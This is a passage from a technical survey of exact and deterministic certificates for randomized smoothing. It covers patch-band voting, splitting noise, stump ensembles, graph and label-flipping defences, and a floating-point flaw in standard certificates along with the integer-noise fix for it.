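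The higher certified accuracy therefore needs an explanation. With 100,000 samples, ordinary smoothing already estimates $p_A$ closely, and σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) is the largest radius that follows from $p_A$ alone. If both methods use the same network and noise, and the Laplace bridge gives a much larger radius, it must be overestimating $p_A$, except near the ceiling that the sample size imposes. Sampling the network on a few hundred images would show how often it overestimates, and a calibration step like RRISE's could turn the result into a guarantee on average. Without that step, the radius is an estimate for the real network, as it is with the 2024 surrogate.

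## Exact certificates from a finite set of noise outcomes

If the noise has only a few possible outcomes, one can compute the probabilities in a certificate exactly by running the model on every noisy version of the input and counting the votes. If 24 of 32 equally likely versions get the label A, then $p_A$ is exactly 0.75. The certificate needs no confidence interval or failure probability α, and the smoothed classifier never abstains for lack of samples. An input can still fail to get a certificate, but only because the leading class's margin is too small.

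Gaussian noise has infinitely many outcomes, so counting the votes exactly requires a different kind of noise and a new proof that the votes change slowly as the image changes. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi found two such kinds of noise that work with any base classifier. One protects against an attacker who controls a small part of the image, and the other protects against small changes anywhere in it.

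### One band of columns at a time

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in any one m by m square at will, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give the base classifier only a vertical band of the image s pixels wide and blank out the rest. The band can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide has w noisy versions. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so each one takes 32 model runs.

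A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band. If the patch starts at column i, the bands it touches start anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1, which is m + s − 1 positions. At worst, the attacker takes all these votes from the leading class and gives them to one rival, which cuts the lead by twice that number. Let $n_c$ be the number of bands that vote for class c. The answer c is safe from every m-by-m patch if, for every other class c′,

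$$n_c \;\ge\; n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c>c'] + 2(m+s-1).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c>c']$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because ties always go to the earlier class.

With 5-by-5 patches and bands 4 pixels wide, a patch touches 8 bands, so the required lead is 16 votes. Suppose 24 bands vote for "cat" and 8 for "dog". The worst patch leaves each class with 16 votes, and "cat" wins the tie because it is earlier in the list, so the certificate holds. If "dog" had the 24 votes, the same patch would change the answer to "cat", so "dog" needs a lead of at least 17.

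The method depends on keeping the visible pixels together. An earlier defence kept randomly scattered pixels visible, but there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST handwritten digit, too many to evaluate them all. Scattered pixels are also more likely to include part of the patch. In an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four scattered pixels do so 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block.

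In the 2020 tests, the band method certified correct answers for 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5-pixel patches, and 83.8% of its answers on unattacked images were correct. The previous certified defence reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On MNIST, the previous defence certified more images (60.4%) than the band method (52.4%). On ImageNet, the band method certified 13.9% of images against 42-by-42-pixel patches.

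### Where the gain over sampling came from

Levine and Feizi also tested a sampled version, which draws bands at random and follows the CERTIFY recipe with α = 0.05. It uses 1,000 samples to choose the candidate and 10,000 to bound its probability. The table gives certified accuracy on validation images for 5-by-5 patches, using the best band width for each version:

| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
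|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 16.3% | 50.4% |
| Exact, one vote per band | 22.2% | 57.4% |
| Exact, with abstention | 53.2% | 58.1% |

Exact counting gained about 6 percentage points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Letting the base classifier abstain added another 31 points on MNIST but less than 1 on CIFAR-10. With abstention, the classifier votes for every class whose score on a band exceeds a threshold, which may be no class or several. Many bands of an MNIST image are entirely black, and a classifier that must name one class then votes arbitrarily. Bands of CIFAR-10 photographs nearly always contain some information. The proof still holds because each band adds either 0 or 1 to each class's count.

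The width of the confidence interval can explain almost none of the gain from exact counting, although Levine and Feizi attribute that gain to the absence of estimation error. With bands 4 pixels wide, the sampled version issues a certificate if its lower bound on $p_A$ exceeds 0.5 + 8/32 = 0.75. The true $p_A$ is a multiple of 1/32, so if it exceeds 0.75, it is at least 0.781. With 10,000 samples the lower bound is typically only 0.007 below the true value, so in these cases it almost always exceeds 0.75 too.

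The shortcut $p_B = 1 - p_A$ (Section 4) is a better explanation. Suppose 20 bands vote for "cat" and four other classes get 3 votes each. "Cat" leads by 17, which is enough for the exact certificate. The sampled version has to treat the 12 other votes as if they all went to one rival, so it abstains however many samples it draws.

The results for different band widths support this. With bands one pixel wide, which probably scatter the votes more, exact counting gained 12.8 points on CIFAR-10. The gain was 2.6 points with bands 11 pixels wide, where a certificate requires a lead of 30 votes out of 32, which leaves almost no votes for other classes. A sampled version with a separate bound for the runner-up would probably recover most of the 7 points. It would still need thousands of model runs, compared with 32 for exact counting, and its certificates could be false.

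### Splitting noise

Bands give no protection against a small change to every pixel, because such a change reaches every band. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) introduced splitting noise for that case. It certifies against perturbations of limited ℓ₁ length, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in the image. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₁ length of 1 could mean changing one value from 0 to 1, or 255 values by one brightness level each.

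For each coordinate i, splitting noise draws a cut $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. When λ is at least one half, a cut below 1 divides the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the model receives the midpoint of the piece that contains $x_i$. A cut above 1 leaves the range whole, and the model receives 0.5, which contains no information about $x_i$. When λ is smaller, there can be several cuts, spaced 2λ apart.

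Suppose a value is 0.3 in the clean image and 0.4 in the perturbed one. A cut at 0.6 puts both in the lower piece, so the model receives 0.3 for either image. A cut at 0.35 separates them, so the model receives 0.175 for the clean image and 0.675 for the perturbed one. Only a cut between the two values makes the model's inputs differ, and the probability of such a cut is 0.1/(2λ).

The certificate follows in three steps for a perturbation with changes $\delta_i$ and ℓ₁ length r:

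1. A cut separates the two values of coordinate i with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in any coordinate is at most $\sum_i|\delta_i|/(2\lambda) = r/(2\lambda)$.
2. If no cut separates any pair of values, the clean and perturbed images produce exactly the same noisy image, so the base classifier gives the same output for both.
3. The probability of any class therefore changes by at most r/(2λ).

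The certificate function is thus a subtraction:

$$c^{\downarrow}(p) = p - \frac{r}{2\lambda}.$$

The leading class can lose this much while the runner-up gains as much, so the certified radius is

$$R = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

With λ = 2, $p_A$ = 0.8 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 1.4, or a total change of 357 brightness levels across all the values in the image. Because the formula is linear, a unanimous vote gives a radius of λ instead of infinity.

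### Linked cuts and a short list of runs

Each cut must be uniformly distributed on its own, but the union bound doesn't require the cuts to be independent, so an exact count is possible.

Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, with q = 255 steps from the lowest to the highest. The cuts can therefore be limited to the 2λq points halfway between levels. Two values that are k levels apart have k of these points between them, so step 1 still holds exactly. If the cut for each value is chosen independently, an exact count would take $(2\lambda q)^d$ model runs for an image with d values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and λ = 0.5, that number has more than 7,000 digits.

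Levine and Feizi instead draw a single base cut and shift it by a fixed offset $v_i$ for each coordinate:

$$s_i = (s_{\text{base}} + v_i) \bmod 2\lambda.$$

Each $s_i$ is still uniform, but the base cut now determines all of them. Computing the certificate takes one model run for each of the 2λq possible base cuts, or 255 runs if λ is 0.5. A pseudorandom generator picks the offsets before training, and they stay fixed afterward. The offsets can be public because the proof covers every perturbation, including one designed by someone who knows all the cuts.

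Giving every coordinate the same cut would also be valid, but it would waste most of the runs. At the highest noise level in the experiments, 2λ is about 12.1, so the shared cut would be above 1 in 92% of runs, and in those runs the model would receive a uniform grey image. With varied offsets, every run has cuts below 1 in about 8% of the coordinates. The choice of offsets had little effect, with the best certified accuracies differing by at most 0.65 percentage points across three random seeds.

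Ordinary additive noise does not allow this kind of linking. For an image with two values, consider a base classifier that returns A if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random amount, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, to both values leaves their difference unchanged, so the point (0.8, 0.2) always gets the label A and (0.6, 0.4) never does. The probability of A therefore falls from 1 to 0 over an ℓ₁ distance of 0.4, whereas independent noise of this kind would limit the drop to 0.4. With splitting noise and one shared cut, the two points produce different noisy inputs only if the cut falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. This happens with probability 0.4, which equals the bound.

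### Accuracy and model runs

The comparison in the 2021 paper is with sampled uniform additive noise, then the best method for ℓ₁ certificates. It used 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best model at each radius. The number of exact runs follows from that model's noise level:

| ℓ₁ radius | Sampled additive noise | Exact splitting noise | Exact model runs |
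|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% | 662 |
| 1 | 60.4% | 63.1% | 1,104 |
| 2 | 47.1% | 51.3% | 2,650 |
| 3 | 38.6% | 42.7% | 2,650 |
| 4 | 27.1% | 36.5% | 3,091 |

The exact method took 0.41 seconds per image at the highest noise level, while the sampled method took 13.44 seconds. The exact method also certified more ImageNet images at all three noise levels tested.

Levine and Feizi also sampled splitting noise with independent cuts to find out how much of the improvement came from exact counting. At moderate noise levels, this did about as well as additive noise, and the exact version beat both. At high noise levels, most of the improvement came from the splitting noise itself. With additive noise at these levels, most noisy values fall in a wide range where they carry no information about the original value, so the network has to learn to ignore the whole range, whereas with splitting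 noise it only has to ignore the number 0.5.

As with the patch defence, exact counting here also removes the shortcut for $p_B$, so not all of its gain comes from removing sampling error. With 100,000 samples, the confidence margin is at most about 0.005, which shortens the radius by at most 0.01λ. At the highest noise level, this reduction is at most 0.06, and the radii of interest are around 4.

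The bound in step 3 is the best possible for an arbitrary base classifier, but the nearest input that changes the answer can still be farther away than R. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses the fact that an adversarial image must also have all its values between 0 and 1, since anyone could otherwise detect it. Its formulas give significantly better ℓ₁ certificates without a new classifier or a different noise distribution.

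### Exact prediction sets

BinCP, the voting method from Section 6, can use any certificate for yes-or-no outcomes, including the one for splitting noise. In 2025, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski combined the two to make the first robust prediction sets from smoothing that involve no sampling. The vote shares are then exact counts. If calibration requires a share of p*, the robust set contains every label whose share is at least

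$$p^{*} - \frac{r}{2\lambda}.$$

The paper prints this bound without r, which is correct only for a radius of 1.

The error budget from Section 6 is no longer necessary, so the calibration target stays at 1 − γ. The prediction set may still miss the true label with probability up to γ.

Setting λ = 0.43 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and requires 220 model runs per image. If p* is 0.6 and the ℓ₁ radius is 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.31, so a label needs 69 of the 220 votes.

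On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found these exact sets to be significantly smaller than sampled sets with Gaussian noise at every radius they compared. Exactness only partly explains this, because the Gaussian sets also hold for all perturbations of Euclidean length r, which include every perturbation of ℓ₁ length r and many more. In the example, Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.23 even if all the probabilities were known. Correcting for 2,000 samples would lower it further, to 0.19, and add about 0.04 to the share of a typical borderline label. The change of noise and the removal of the correction therefore seem to matter about equally here.

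The exact sets also have a maximum radius. With p* = 0.6, the threshold reaches zero at r = 1.2λ (0.52 in the example), and beyond that radius every set contains every label. This limit comes from the linear certificate function, so more computation cannot raise it.

### Why Gaussian noise resists exact counting

Splitting noise works because a clean image and its perturbed version often become the same noisy image. But if one replaces Gaussian noise with a fixed list of $N$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$ and adds each of them to the input, the noisy images $x+\varepsilon_j$ and $\tilde x+\varepsilon_k$ are equal only if the perturbation $\tilde x-x$ equals $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_k$. For any other perturbation, the two sets of noisy images have nothing in common. A base classifier could then return A on all of the first set and B on all of the second, so even a unanimous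 vote at $x$ would prove nothing about $\tilde x$.

No practical list is long enough to avoid this problem. There are 2³⁰⁷² ways to brighten some of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one level each, and none of these perturbations has a Euclidean length above 0.22. N noise vectors have at most N² differences, so N would have to exceed 10⁴⁶² for the sets even to overlap for every one of these perturbations.

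Linking the noise across coordinates does not help either. The Gaussian proof relies on the joint distribution of the noise, which is the same in every direction when the coordinates are independent. If all coordinates shared one Gaussian draw, the noise would move the image along a single line, and the noisy versions of the original image and of an image perturbed in any other direction would again have no overlap.

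Converting an ℓ₁ certificate into a Euclidean one loses most of the radius, because a perturbation of Euclidean length r in d dimensions can have an ℓ₁ length of up to r√d. An ℓ₁ radius of 4 therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on a 224-by-224 colour image.

Kao and colleagues published an exact Euclidean method in 2020. According to Levine and Feizi, its computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To keep the computation practical, the method adds noise in a low-dimensional space inside the network, after several layers whose sensitivity it has to bound by other means. Kao and colleagues considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

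### Other distances

Splitting noise extends to some other ways of measuring a perturbation. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies against perturbations for which $\sum_i|\delta_i|^p$ is small, with p between 0 and 1. This measure suits an attacker who changes a few values a lot, because many small changes add up to more than one large change of the same total size.

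The 2022 method draws the spacing between cuts at random for each coordinate. For a fixed spacing Λ, the probability that a cut separates two values a distance δ apart rises linearly with δ until it reaches 1 at δ = Λ, then stays there. Averaging these curves over different spacings always gives a concave curve, and the right mixture of spacings can reproduce $|\delta|^p$ up to a constant factor. The union bound then limits the probability that a cut separates two inputs in any coordinate to the sum of the probabilities for each coordinate.

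An exact count also needs a finite list of equally likely outcomes, which the ideal mixture doesn't provide. Levine and Feizi therefore use an optimisation program to find a mixture that provides one and whose curve comes close to the desired curve without exceeding it. The approximation only affects how much information about the input the model receives, so the certificates remain exact.

For p = 1/2, they certified 42.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 40, which covers any change to six values, compared with 28.7% from converting the 2021 certificates. The new method took up to 18,000 model runs per image and also worked on ImageNet. In the limiting case p = 0, where only the number of changed pixels counts, the exact version certified somewhat less than its sampled counterpart but ran much faster.

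Euclidean distance would require a curve proportional to δ², which is flat at zero and then steepens, and no mixture of spacings can produce one. So Levine and Feizi left exact Euclidean certificates at ImageNet scale as an open problem. In April 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* still described statistically valid certification as reliant on large-scale sampling. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues get exact probabilities for one family of tree-based models by restricting the model instead of the noise.

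## Exact certificates from the structure of the model

Gaussian noise has too many outcomes to list, but one can still compute $p_A$ exactly if the base classifier is simple enough. The methods in this section restrict the base classifier or use its known structure, unlike the enumeration methods of Section 8, which work with any base classifier but restrict the noise.

### Decision stumps

A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a cut-off and returns one of two scores between 0 and 1. An ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and returns class 1 if the average exceeds one half. Ensembles of stumps and trees are popular for tabular data, such as medical or financial records.

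Horváth and colleagues smooth such an ensemble with ordinary Gaussian noise. They group the stumps by the feature each one uses, so each group's total score depends on only one noisy feature. Because the noise is independent across features, the group totals are independent too.

The distribution of the overall total can therefore be built up one feature at a time. Suppose feature i contributes the score $v_{ij}$ with probability $\pi_{ij}$, which is the Gaussian probability of the interval between two neighbouring cut-offs. If $P_i(t)$ is the probability that the first i features add up to t, then

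$$P_i(t)=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,P_{i-1}(t-v_{ij}).$$

The calculation starts with a total of 0, which has probability 1. After the last feature, the probabilities of all totals above the decision threshold add up to the exact probability of class 1.

### A two-feature example

This example uses the input (0.7, 0.4), σ = 0.5 and an ensemble of three stumps. The first adds 0.6 if feature 1 exceeds 0.2 and 0.1 otherwise. The second adds 0.8 if feature 1 exceeds 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise. The third adds 0.2 if feature 2 exceeds 0.9 and 0.7 otherwise. The ensemble returns class 1 if the total exceeds 1.5.

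Under noise, feature 1 contributes 0.4, 0.9 or 1.4, with probabilities 0.159, 0.341 and 0.500. Feature 2 contributes 0.7 with probability 0.841 and 0.2 with probability 0.159. The six combinations give four totals:

| Total | Combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 + 0.7, 0.9 + 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.7, 1.4 + 0.2 | 0.367 |
| 2.1 | 1.4 + 0.7 | 0.421 |

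Class 1 has probability 0.787, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.787), or 0.40. CERTIFY with 1,000 samples would typically report about 0.33.

Merging equal totals keeps the calculation small. With 500 stumps on 500 different features there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and without rounding nearly all of them would in general have different totals. Horváth and colleagues round every score to a multiple of 1/Δ, usually with Δ = 100, so M stumps have at most MΔ + 1 possible totals. If the stumps use d features, the cut-offs create M + d intervals, and the method updates the table of totals once for each interval. This takes about MΔ(M + d) steps, or 50 million in this case. Certifying about 2,000 images with over 500 stumps took 3 seconds, or 1.2 seconds in single precision.

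The certificate is still exact when the scores are rounded, because the rounded ensemble is the model the user deploys. Rounding can affect accuracy, but the results hardly changed for Δ above about 50. With only two or three score levels, some ensembles returned the same class for every input.

The method also accounts for changes to categorical features, such as a person's occupation, without adding noise to them. For each categorical feature, it computes the most that a change could lower the total. It then adds up the largest of these amounts and raises the threshold by their sum. In the example, if one such change could lower the total by 0.5, the total from the numerical features would have to exceed 2.0. This happens with probability 0.42, so the input gets no certificate against that attack.

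### The gap that 100,000 samples leave

Horváth and colleagues certified the same ensembles by sampling and by exact calculation, on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 5. They used uniform noise for ℓ₁ and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 for ℓ₂:

| Noise samples | Average ℓ₁ radius | Average ℓ₂ radius | Certified accuracy at ℓ₂ radius 1.5 | At ℓ₂ radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.809 | 0.680 | 0% | 0% |
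| 1,000 | 3.337 | 1.102 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3.430 | 1.403 | 75.0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 3.456 | 1.627 | 78.1% | 0% |
| Exact | 3.467 | 2.161 | 79.0% | 65.3% |

With 100,000 samples, the ℓ₁ average from sampling was almost as large as the exact one, because the ℓ₁ radius is linear in $p_A$ and a small error in $p_A$ changes it little at any radius. For ℓ₂, the exact average was still a third larger. Nearly all of this gap comes from the ceiling in Section 3, which is 1.91 for these settings. The two methods certify almost the same images below that radius, but sampling certifies none above it, while the exact method certifies 5.9% of images even at radius 3.5. Certifying that radius, which is 7σ, by sampling would take about five trillion unanimous votes.

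The exact method returns σΦ⁻¹($p_A$), the largest radius that $p_A$ can justify, so a sampled radius above it would be an error. This happens only if the lower bound from sampling is above $p_A$, which has probability at most α. Stump ensembles could therefore be used to test sampling code, by counting how often the sampled radius exceeds the exact one.

The method still works if trees replace groups of stumps, but only if no two trees use the same feature, because their scores would otherwise depend on each other. Ordinary random forests do not meet this condition. Horváth and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant in practice, since earlier work found tree ensembles much more sensitive to perturbations than stump ensembles.

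### Node deletions with the same effect

A graph neural network can classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each layer passes messages between neighbours, so a two-layer model's prediction for a target node depends only on the nodes within two steps of it, which make up its receptive field.

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) protects against an attacker who rewrites all the features of a few nodes. Its main method randomly deletes edges and masks nodes, then estimates the class probabilities with Clopper–Pearson bounds. An appendix describes a version that can work without Monte Carlo sampling. It keeps the target node and k randomly chosen other nodes from the receptive field, and deletes the rest.

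Many of these deletions have the same effect, because a node that has lost its connection to the target can't influence the answer. In the paper's example, the receptive field has ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9. Node 0 is the target and k = 3, so there are 84 ways to choose which three of the other nodes to keep. Keeping nodes 1, 3 and 6 leaves node 6 disconnected from the target, and keeping 1, 3 and 7 leaves node 7 disconnected. Only nodes 0, 1 and 3 matter in both cases, so one model run covers both choices and counts for 2 of the 84.

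The algorithm grows connected groups of nodes outward from the target. For a connected group S with neighbours N in a receptive field of m nodes, the number of choices it represents is

$$\binom{m-|N|-|S|}{k+1-|S|}.$$

The remaining kept nodes must be neither in S nor next to it. In the example, S has three nodes and five neighbours, so there is one more node to choose from two candidates.

The certificate depends on D, the highest probability that a message from an attacked node reaches the target. The attack can change any class probability by at most D, so it can't change the answer if $p_A - D > p_B + D$. In the example, each node other than the target survives in a third of the choices, so D is at most a third when one of them is attacked. The answer is then certified if $p_A$ exceeds $p_B$ by more than two thirds. The target always survives, so this version can't protect against changes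 to the target's own features.

Scholten and colleagues count exactly only if there are at most 100,000 choices, and otherwise sample. When they kept 10% of each receptive field, about half of the certificates on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, were exact. The exact ones required running the model on only 28% of the choices on average. Keeping 3% made 72% of the certificates exact, but the model then receives little beyond the target. In a densely connected graph, few nodes get cut off, and grouping the choices can take longer than listing them.

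Computing the probabilities exactly probably makes these certificates only slightly larger. The condition is linear in the probabilities, as with ℓ₁ noise, and the main method's sampled certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 samples.

### A bound for flipped training labels

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some of the training labels, for example by reporting spam as legitimate mail. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction together as the base classifier. The noise flips each training label with probability q, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that most of the resulting models would predict. A certificate states how many training labels could change without changing this prediction.

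Sampling would mean training a new model from scratch for each noise draw, which Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, calls "wildly intractable". The defence avoids this by using least-squares regression on fixed features. These can come from a network trained on other data or without labels, so the attacker can't influence them by flipping labels. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the trained model returns class 1 if

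$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i \ge \tfrac12,$$

where $y_i$ is the i-th training label and the weights $w_i$ depend only on the features. Under label noise, the left side is a sum of independent terms. Its exact distribution still has up to 2ⁿ values, so Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the probability of class 0 with the Chernoff inequality:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_i w_i y_i' \le \tfrac12\right]\;\le\;\min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t w_i y_i'}\right].$$

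Here $y_i'$ is the noisy label. The inequality holds because $e^{t(1/2-\sum_i w_i y_i')}$ is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the sum is at most one half, so its average can't be smaller than the probability. Independence turns the average into a product, and finding the best t is a search over one number. Subtracting the bound from 1 gives a lower bound p on the probability of class 1, which certifies up to r flips, where

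$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}\right\rfloor.$$

The result is deterministic but not exact, because the Chernoff inequality understates p and the formula for r is loose. A tight radius, based on the same Neyman–Pearson argument as the Gaussian radius, certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.

A small case shows both losses. Suppose 21 training labels have equal weight, all are 1, and q is 0.2. These are the flips that each combination certifies:

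| Probability of class 0 | Formula above | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound, 0.0092 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact, 0.00097 | 3 | 6 |

The smoothed answer in fact stays the same under 10 flips, but proving that would require more information than p. The table of totals from the stump method could probably replace the Chernoff bound here, if one rounded the weights to a grid. The gain would matter less on large data sets, because r grows with the logarithm of the probability of class 0, and a tenfold error in that probability reduces r by only one or two flips at this noise level.

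On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, sampling would be inadequate even if retraining took no time. With q = 0.0001, the defence correctly classified and certified 81.3% of test images against 23 flips, while 23 flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended model's answers. Even with the tight radius, certifying 23 flips at this q requires a class 0 probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁹³. A unanimous vote of 100,000 retrained models would not certify a single flip. Computing such small probabilities requires high-precision arithmetic, and for smaller q the computation soon took too long.

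On CIFAR-10, half of the test images had correct, certified answers against up to 175 flips among 50,000 labels.

### Later certificates without smoothing

Most of the newer deterministic certificates for graph networks don't use random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a hash function to divide the graph into fixed subgraphs, runs the network on each, and counts the votes. This method resembles the use of pixel bands in Section 8. Changing one edge alters at most one vote, so the certificate depends only on the leading class's margin.

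An attacker can add a node with many edges, and these could affect many subgraphs. A second version therefore splits each edge into two directed ones and puts all the edges leaving a node into the same subgraph, so a manipulated node alters only one vote however many edges it has. AGNNCert's certified accuracy in classifying nodes was about 70% when the attacker could make 200 changes to nodes, edges and features. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the same division to poisoned training graphs and trains a separate classifier on each set of subgraphs.

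Other methods certify a network directly, without a vote. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses a constraint solver to search for a successful attack. The test is complete, so an attack exists for any prediction that fails it.

Training an extremely wide network is equivalent to a simpler method whose response to label changes can be written as an optimisation problem. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to certify networks exactly against flipped labels. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), solving the optimisation problem is practical only for a few hundred training points. The later paper gives a version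 that runs in polynomial time and handles MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improve on ensembles that train each model on a separate part of the data. The usual certificate assumes that a single flipped label can change a model's vote. They instead calculate how many flips it takes to change each vote. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten models certified this way than for 1,000 models certified under the usual assumption. Their main results are for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. They also apply the method to the smoothed linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which is the only case where they use it with smoothing.

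### What each method gives up

| Method | Class probability | Permitted model | Attack covered | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump ensembles | exact | stumps, or trees with no shared features | changes to input features | no neural networks |
| Grouped node deletions | exact for small receptive fields | any message-passing network | new features for a few nodes, but not the target | most of the neighbourhood |
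| Label-flipping defence | lower bound | linear model on fixed features | flipped training labels | learning features from the labels |
| AGNNCert | exact vote count | any message-passing network | changed nodes, edges and features | each vote sees only part of the graph |

The loss of accuracy can be modest on easy tasks. The label-flipping defence distinguished the digits 1 and 7 with 94.5% accuracy on clean data, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The stump ensembles classified about 96% of their digit images correctly. Neither result is strong evidence about accuracy on ImageNet, where a model that uses one pixel at a time would be nearly useless.

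Exact ℓ₂ certificates seem clearly worth having for tabular data, where stumps are already competitive. For photographs, replacing the neural network would usually reduce accuracy far more than sampling error does, except at radii above the sampling ceiling. For the label-flipping defence, sampling could not have produced the Dogfish certificates with any realistic amount of computation.

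## Failures that a confidence correction does not cover

A Clopper–Pearson bound accounts only for the chance of an unlucky set of noise samples. It assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the Gaussian distribution in the theorem, and that the input was fixed before the noise was drawn. Real systems can break each of these assumptions, and neither a smaller α nor a larger n corrects for this.

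### A classifier that detects rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) used this rounding to build a classifier that receives false certificates.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a pixel has the value 0.824. Noise of −0.801 turns it into 0.023. Any noisy value near zero that starts from 0.824 is a whole number of thousandths, because the pixel value and the noise are both whole numbers of thousandths. If the pixel starts at 0, the noisy value is the noise itself, which can be 0.0234. A classifier can tell that 0.0234 did not come from 0.824 by subtracting 0.824, adding it back and checking whether the value has changed. The subtraction gives −0.801 after rounding, and the addition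 then gives 0.023 instead of 0.0234.

Voráček and Hein applied this test to a single pixel of value 210/255, about 0.82, with σ = 0.5. Their base classifier returns class 1 if the noisy value passes the test. With 100,000 noise samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies class 1 up to a radius of 1.9, and the looser Hoeffding bound in their published example certifies 1.26. A pixel value of 0 is within both radii, and by the Clopper–Pearson certificate class 1 should have a probability of at least 0.98 there. Class 1's measured share was 0.46, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class.

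The vote count is accurate in this example, but the error lies in the certificate function, which relies on overlap between the noisy versions of nearby inputs. In floating-point arithmetic they may hardly overlap, as with the fixed list of noise vectors in Section 8. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image has a neighbour, at most two brightness levels away in each value, that shares only about two in ten million of its noisy versions.

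The same test works on whole images if the classifier checks every pixel. For each CIFAR-10 test image, brightening 512 random values by one level, a perturbation of length below 0.09, reduced the probability of the certified class from nearly 1 to at most 0.2. Voráček and Hein also describe a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images that each have an adversarial example within distance 1. They checked it with only 100 noise samples per image because a full run takes about a day on 64 processor cores.

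A company that knew an auditor's test images could attach such a classifier to a normal network and get excellent certificates. Failures of this kind seem unlikely to happen by accident, because Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones on the ordinary networks they tested.

### Integer noise

To make the certificates sound, Voráček and Hein round each noisy image to whole brightness levels before the network receives it. The radius theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the rounding can count as part of it and the formula stays the same. The software that generates Gaussian noise makes rounding errors too, so they draw the rounded noise directly:

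1. Before certification, compute the probability of each whole-number noise value with high-precision software, and divide the integers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 among the noise values in proportion.
2. For each value in the image, draw a random 64-bit integer and look up the noise value it belongs to.
3. Add the noise to the image value. Both are integers, so the sum is exact.
4. If a random integer falls on the border between two noise values, count that noisy copy as a vote against the candidate class.

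Step 4 hardly ever applies. For 100,000 noisy copies of a 224-by-224 colour image, the chance that it applies even once is about four in a million.

In the one-pixel example, this method certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the other point. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two of 500 images.

The extra time depends on whether each image gets its own noise:

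| Time per image | Standard method | Integer noise, shared by all images | Integer noise, new for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 samples | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Soundness is therefore nearly free only if all images share one set of noise, which has a drawback discussed below.

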